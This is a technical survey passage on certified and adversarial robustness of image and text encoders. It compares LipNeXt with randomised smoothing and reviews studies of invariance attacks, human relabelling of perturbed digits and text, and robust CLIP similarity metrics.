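Keeping matrices orthogonal while training a large network is difficult in practice, because an ordinary gradient step makes them non-orthogonal. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead multiplies each matrix by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix (one whose transpose is its negative). This exponential is always orthogonal, so the product is too. Because each step is small, a few terms of the exponential's power series are accurate enough. Once per pass through the data, the algorithm resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal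 one.

LipNeXt must also combine information from neighbouring parts of an image. Attention has no simple Lipschitz limit, and an ordinary convolution generally changes lengths. Hu and colleagues replace both with shifts, which move some of the channels one position up, down, left or right and leave the rest in place. The activation takes the absolute value of some coordinates, which cannot increase the distance between two inputs. The whole network therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

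Hu and colleagues trained separate models on all 1,000 ImageNet classes for two ℓ2 perturbation budgets. BRONet and LiResNet are earlier networks of the same general kind.

| Network | Weights | Budget ε | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, with generated training images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
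| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt's gain in certified accuracy is clear at a budget of 1 but only half a point at 36/255, where BRONet, unlike LipNeXt, had extra training images. Increasing the model's size seems to help. On 400 of the classes, quadrupling the width of a 32-layer LipNeXt raised certified accuracy at a budget of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

Accuracy on clean images is still low, at best about 21 points below the gradient-penalised Swin-B, though that network's robustness is unproven. The budget of 36/255 is an ℓ2 length of 0.14. Changing every channel of every pixel in a 224×224 image by 4/255 gives a perturbation about 43 times as long.

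### Choosing between the two guarantees

| | Randomised smoothing | Lipschitz-bounded network |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | almost any existing one, with weights unchanged | a special design, trained from the start |
| What the proof covers | the average over noise | the network itself |
| Certainty | a small chance of error from sampling | no sampling error |
| Passes to certify one image | about 10,000 | 1 |
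| Norm in these results | ℓ2 | ℓ2 |

Hu and colleagues report that smoothing methods typically keep the chance of a false certificate below 0.1%, which they consider too high for security-critical systems. They also note that most tests of smoothing have used 1,000 images or fewer because of the computation required.

The certified accuracies don't show which method is better. At a budget of 1, smoothed CLIP was certified on 50.0% of images and LipNeXt on 22.4%, but smoothed CLIP classified images into only 50 classes and was trained on far more data.

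Smoothing is the only one of the two methods that is currently practical for a developer who already depends on CLIP. LipNeXt is a classifier, and Hu and colleagues leave training on image–text pairs to future work. LipNeXt's internal embedding does have a guaranteed limit on movement, because the layers before the final one also have a combined Lipschitz constant of at most 1. But a limit of 0.14 is useful only if embeddings of different images are much further apart than that, and certified class accuracy doesn't measure those distances directly.

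## Tests of whether a stable embedding still separates meanings

Stability tests count any movement of the embedding under a small perturbation as a fault, but some small perturbations change what an input means, and the embedding should move when they do. In the extreme case, called collapse, the encoder gives every input the same embedding. Robust training can push a useful network part of the way there, and the clearest evidence of this comes from handwritten digits. Robust versions of CLIP match human judgments of which images look alike more closely than the original does, but some are worse at telling categories apart.

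### Two meanings within one budget

Let x and x′ be inputs with different meanings, no more than ε apart. If an encoder f moves by at most δ under any perturbation within ε, then f(x) and f(x′) are at most δ apart, because x′ is just a perturbed copy of x. Now let h be a system built on the encoder, whose output changes by at most K per unit of embedding movement. Then

$$|h(f(x'))-h(f(x))|\;\le\;K\,\|f(x')-f(x)\|_2\;\le\;K\delta$$

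If δ = 0.1 and a system's output must differ by 1 between the two inputs, K must be at least 10. A meaningless perturbation that moves the embedding by 0.1 in the same direction would also change the output by 1, so the system loses the stability that the encoder gained.

The conflict also appears in the training loss if x and x′ are both training images. FARE pulls the embedding of every input near x, including x′, towards the original embedding of x. It also pulls the embedding of x′ towards its own original embedding. If the two original embeddings are a distance D apart, the losses for x and x′ add up to at least D²/2, whatever the weights. If x′ is not in the training data, the loss does not reflect the conflict.

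Stability and insensitivity to changes in meaning are separate properties in principle. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a linear map. The map's largest singular value limits how strongly its output can respond to an input change, while its smallest determines how weakly it can respond, and the two can vary independently. A training method could therefore reduce harmful sensitivity and keep the useful kind, but only if it can distinguish them, which a norm can't do because it measures only the size of a change.

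### Digits that people relabel and networks don't

An invariance attack looks for a small change that alters the correct label but not the network's answer. Jacobsen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white. Faint grey strokes can turn a 1 into a 4 for a human reader, but rounding removes them, so the rounded image is the same as before. This classifier would look very robust under ordinary attacks.

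Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the work with larger budgets and more tests. They created their images from MNIST digits without using any network:

1. Take a test digit and collect training digits with other labels.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize those digits slightly, and keep the version closest to the test digit.
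3. Move each pixel of the test digit towards that version by at most ε.

An ℓ0 version limits the number of changed pixels instead. It groups the differing pixels into clusters, tries every combination of clusters, and uses an image generator to pick the result that looks most like the new digit. In successful images, about 26 of the 784 pixels were changed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

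Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The automated ℓ∞ attack succeeded on 21% of digits at ε = 0.3 and 37% at ε = 0.4. The handmade changes succeeded on 26% and 88% respectively, so the automated attack missed many possible changes of meaning at the larger ε.

The reported ℓ0 success rate of 55% is probably too high under the 70% rule. Tramèr and colleagues also report that 34 of the 100 digits kept their label and 18 produced no consensus, which leaves 48. Jacobsen and colleagues give 48 in their text and 55 in their table. The 55 figure may count every digit whose most common label changed.

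The next table covers only digits that people relabelled. It gives the share for which each network agreed with the new label.

| Network | ℓ0 attack | ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ at 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS (rounds pixels) | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The robust networks all did worse than the undefended one, but this comparison is uncertain because the ε = 0.3 column is based on only about 21 digits and the result depends on which undefended network is used. The undefended network in the 2019 paper agreed with people on 54% of the ℓ0 digits and none of the ℓ∞ digits, about the same as the network with ℓ∞ adversarial training (56% and 0%).

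Tramèr and colleagues supported the main claim with a better-controlled experiment. They trained one architecture at a range of ℓ∞ budgets, and its agreement with people fell as the budget rose.

Certificates don't prevent this failure. One digit classifier had a proven accuracy of at least 87% at ε = 0.4. On the 100 automated images at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with the human labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the label stays the same even when the digit has changed.

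Training doesn't expose the error because MNIST digits are centred and tidy, so the data contain few examples of one digit drawn almost on top of another. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data improved agreement with people, but networks trained this way at large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

### Whether a smaller budget solves the problem

An obvious objection is that the budget was too large. A limit of 0.4 lets an attacker turn a white background nearly mid-grey, and is 25 times the 4/255 used to train many robust CLIP encoders. If ε is smaller than the smallest perturbation that changes an image's meaning, no invariance attack within the budget can succeed.

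Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested networks on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. Their best network was 73.71% accurate under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 then tried to label the 2,629 attacked images the network got wrong. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the full test set. For 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network.

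If people correctly labeled every image the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. A network could therefore get a perfect score on this benchmark only by giving some labels that people no longer consider correct. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49%.

The 7% is a rough estimate because the only judges were three people who worked on the project. They also mislabelled about 11% of the same images before the attack, so some of the invalid images were unclear to begin with. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. Even so, some perturbations within a standard budget do seem to change an image's meaning, at least in 32×32 images.

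Shrinking the budget leaves larger meaningless changes uncovered. Tramèr and colleagues show that replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple takes a perturbation of ℓ2 length 19, while random noise of the same length is invisible. No single ℓ2 budget can therefore include the noise and exclude the pineapple. They also prove that finding a distance that always ranks images correctly by meaning is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

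A smaller training budget didn't remove the effect on digits either. Networks trained at ε = 0.1 still missed more changes of meaning than an undefended network, even though the test images lay outside that budget. A smaller budget therefore avoids the direct contradiction, but training can still make a network ignore larger changes that matter.

Replacing the norm with a learned distance might help. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning*, Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh (2023) report that this improved resistance to both kinds of attack, but they describe the results as preliminary.

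### Small edits that reverse a sentence

The problem is harder to avoid in text, because changing a single letter can reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "The drug is now approved" becomes "The drug is not approved". An encoder whose output never changed under one-letter edits would give both sentences the same embedding, so a search engine using those embeddings couldn't tell them apart.

Word substitutions are risky for a similar reason. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" fit many of the same sentences, so an attack program that picks words with similar vectors, or words suggested by a language model, can replace a word with its opposite and reverse the meaning.

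Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to judge reviews altered by nine word-substitution attacks, all of which had fooled a classifier. People gave the original label to 88.78% of unaltered reviews but only 71.86% of altered ones. They suspected computer changes in 60.3% of the altered reviews.

| Attack | People who gave the original label |
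|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% |
| CLARE | 55.4% |
| PSO | 63.5% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| FGA | 84.2% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% |
| IGA | 87.5% |

Guessing between the two labels would score 50%, which means that many of the BAE and CLARE reviews no longer expressed a clear opinion. For the last four attacks, the difference from unaltered reviews was not statistically significant.

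These results affect how to interpret the RobustEmbed experiments, which used four of the same attacks. Some BAE edits may change the correct label, in which case a model that keeps the original label is wrong. TextFooler gives clearer evidence because people nearly always agreed with the original label after its edits. RobustEmbed roughly halved TextFooler's success rate, so much of the improvement is probably real.

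Typos can also change one word into another. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed two unrestricted character edits, the attack changed "bear" to "beer" and "bananas" to "bandanas". An image generator using the LEAF text encoder drew the new objects, so the encoder still separated these words. LEAF was trained under a rule that edits could not create new English words.

Training without that rule blurs class names, and the damage was greater with two edits allowed per sentence than with one. With two edits, accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures was 53.3% without the rule and 70.5% with it. Accuracy on unedited news articles was about 78% in both cases, because sorting news into four broad topics is too easy a test to detect this blurring.

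### Agreement with human judgements of similarity

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested image encoders more directly. In each trial, people had decided which of two images was more similar to a reference image, and the encoder's choice was the image whose embedding had the higher cosine similarity to the reference. Of the two datasets, NIGHTS contains synthetic images that differ in properties such as pose, colour, shape and number of objects, and BAPPS contains small image patches with distortions such as blur.

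The researchers fine-tuned the encoders on ImageNet at 4/255, without using similarity judgements. The table shows how often the encoders' choices matched people's, where guessing would score 50%. The attack changed the reference image by up to 4/255.

| Encoder | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ConvNeXt-B) | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
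| with FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| with TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
| DINO (ViT-B/16) | 90.2% | 1.1% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| with FARE | 90.9% | 72.2% | 74.4% | 23.7% |

Robust training improved agreement with human similarity judgments even on clean images, where it usually lowers classification accuracy. The gain appeared in all four CLIP encoders tested, but it was small for DINO on NIGHTS. Croce and colleagues suggest that robust training suppresses fine patterns that people don't notice, so the embedding depends more on shape and content.

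The original CLIP probably contains the same information but gives it less weight. After further training on human judgements from NIGHTS, the ordinary ConvNeXt encoder scored 95.4% on clean images and the FARE version 95.3%. Robust training seems to have given CLIP a better default measure of similarity. Ordinary training on human judgements can also provide this, but only the robust versions kept their agreement with those judgements under attack.

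High agreement on NIGHTS didn't guarantee that an encoder would separate categories well. Croce and colleagues also used the encoders to detect pornographic images by finding the most similar image in a collection of 1,500 labelled safe, unsafe or borderline. The attack tried to make the detector classify unsafe images as safe, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Encoder (ConvNeXt-B) | Safe, clean | Unsafe, clean | Unsafe, attacked |
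|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 89.4% | 91.6% | 4.2% |
| FARE | 88.6% | 92.2% | 75.0% |
| FARE, then NIGHTS judgements | 78.4% | 85.0% | 78.8% |
| TeCoA | 74.2% | 79.0% | 70.4% |

Without further training, TeCoA matched human judgements on NIGHTS best, but it lost 13 to 15 points here on clean images. FARE lost almost nothing, probably because it is anchored to the original embedding. Training FARE on the NIGHTS judgements improved its similarity score but made it separate categories less well. The accuracies under attack may be too high, since the attacker knew the encoder but not the labelled collection.

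### Rebuilding an input from its embedding

Reconstructing an image from its embedding tests what the embedding retains, without the need to choose a task in advance. Croce and colleagues started from a plain grey image and used gradients to adjust it so that its embedding came as close as possible to that of a photograph. The result looked like noise with the original CLIP, but with FARE it was a recognisable version of the photograph's content.

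In the original CLIP, noise and a real photograph can have very similar embeddings, which is a failure to separate meanings. Robust training made such pairs harder to find. Tramèr and colleagues mention a similar result from Engstrom and others (*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, 2019), who found that robust classifiers rarely gave nearly identical internal outputs to images with different labels. These results are compatible with the digit experiments, which tested final decisions under small changes. Reconstruction starts far from the photograph, so it can miss a small change of meaning that the encoder ignores.

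Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried the same approach with text. They embedded 100 photo captions, then started from random tokens and searched for text whose embedding matched each caption's. The table gives the share of the original words that appeared anywhere in the text they found, followed by BLEU, a score out of 100 that also depends on word order.

| CLIP model | Words, original | Words, LEAF | BLEU, original | BLEU, LEAF |
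|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 34.4% | 46.4% | 8.3 | 12.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | 33.5% | 49.0% | 8.9 | 13.7 |
| ViT-g/14 | 43.7% | 54.8% | 5.6 | 12.2 |

The search recovered 11 to 16 percentage points more of the words from LEAF's embeddings than from the original ones, so training against typos doesn't seem to have erased the content of captions. The search also found closer matches for LEAF's embeddings (a cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.89 for ViT-L/14), perhaps because a smoother encoder is easier to search. The original embeddings could contain just as many of the words in a form that this search can't recover, so the training may not have added any information.

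The low BLEU scores show that word order was mostly lost with both encoders. When meaning depends on word order, as in "the dog chased the man" and "the man chased the dog", recovering the right words is weak evidence that the embedding kept the meaning. A stricter test would use pairs like these, along with sentences paired with their negations, and compare the distance between the two embeddings in each pair with how far a harmless typo can move an embedding.
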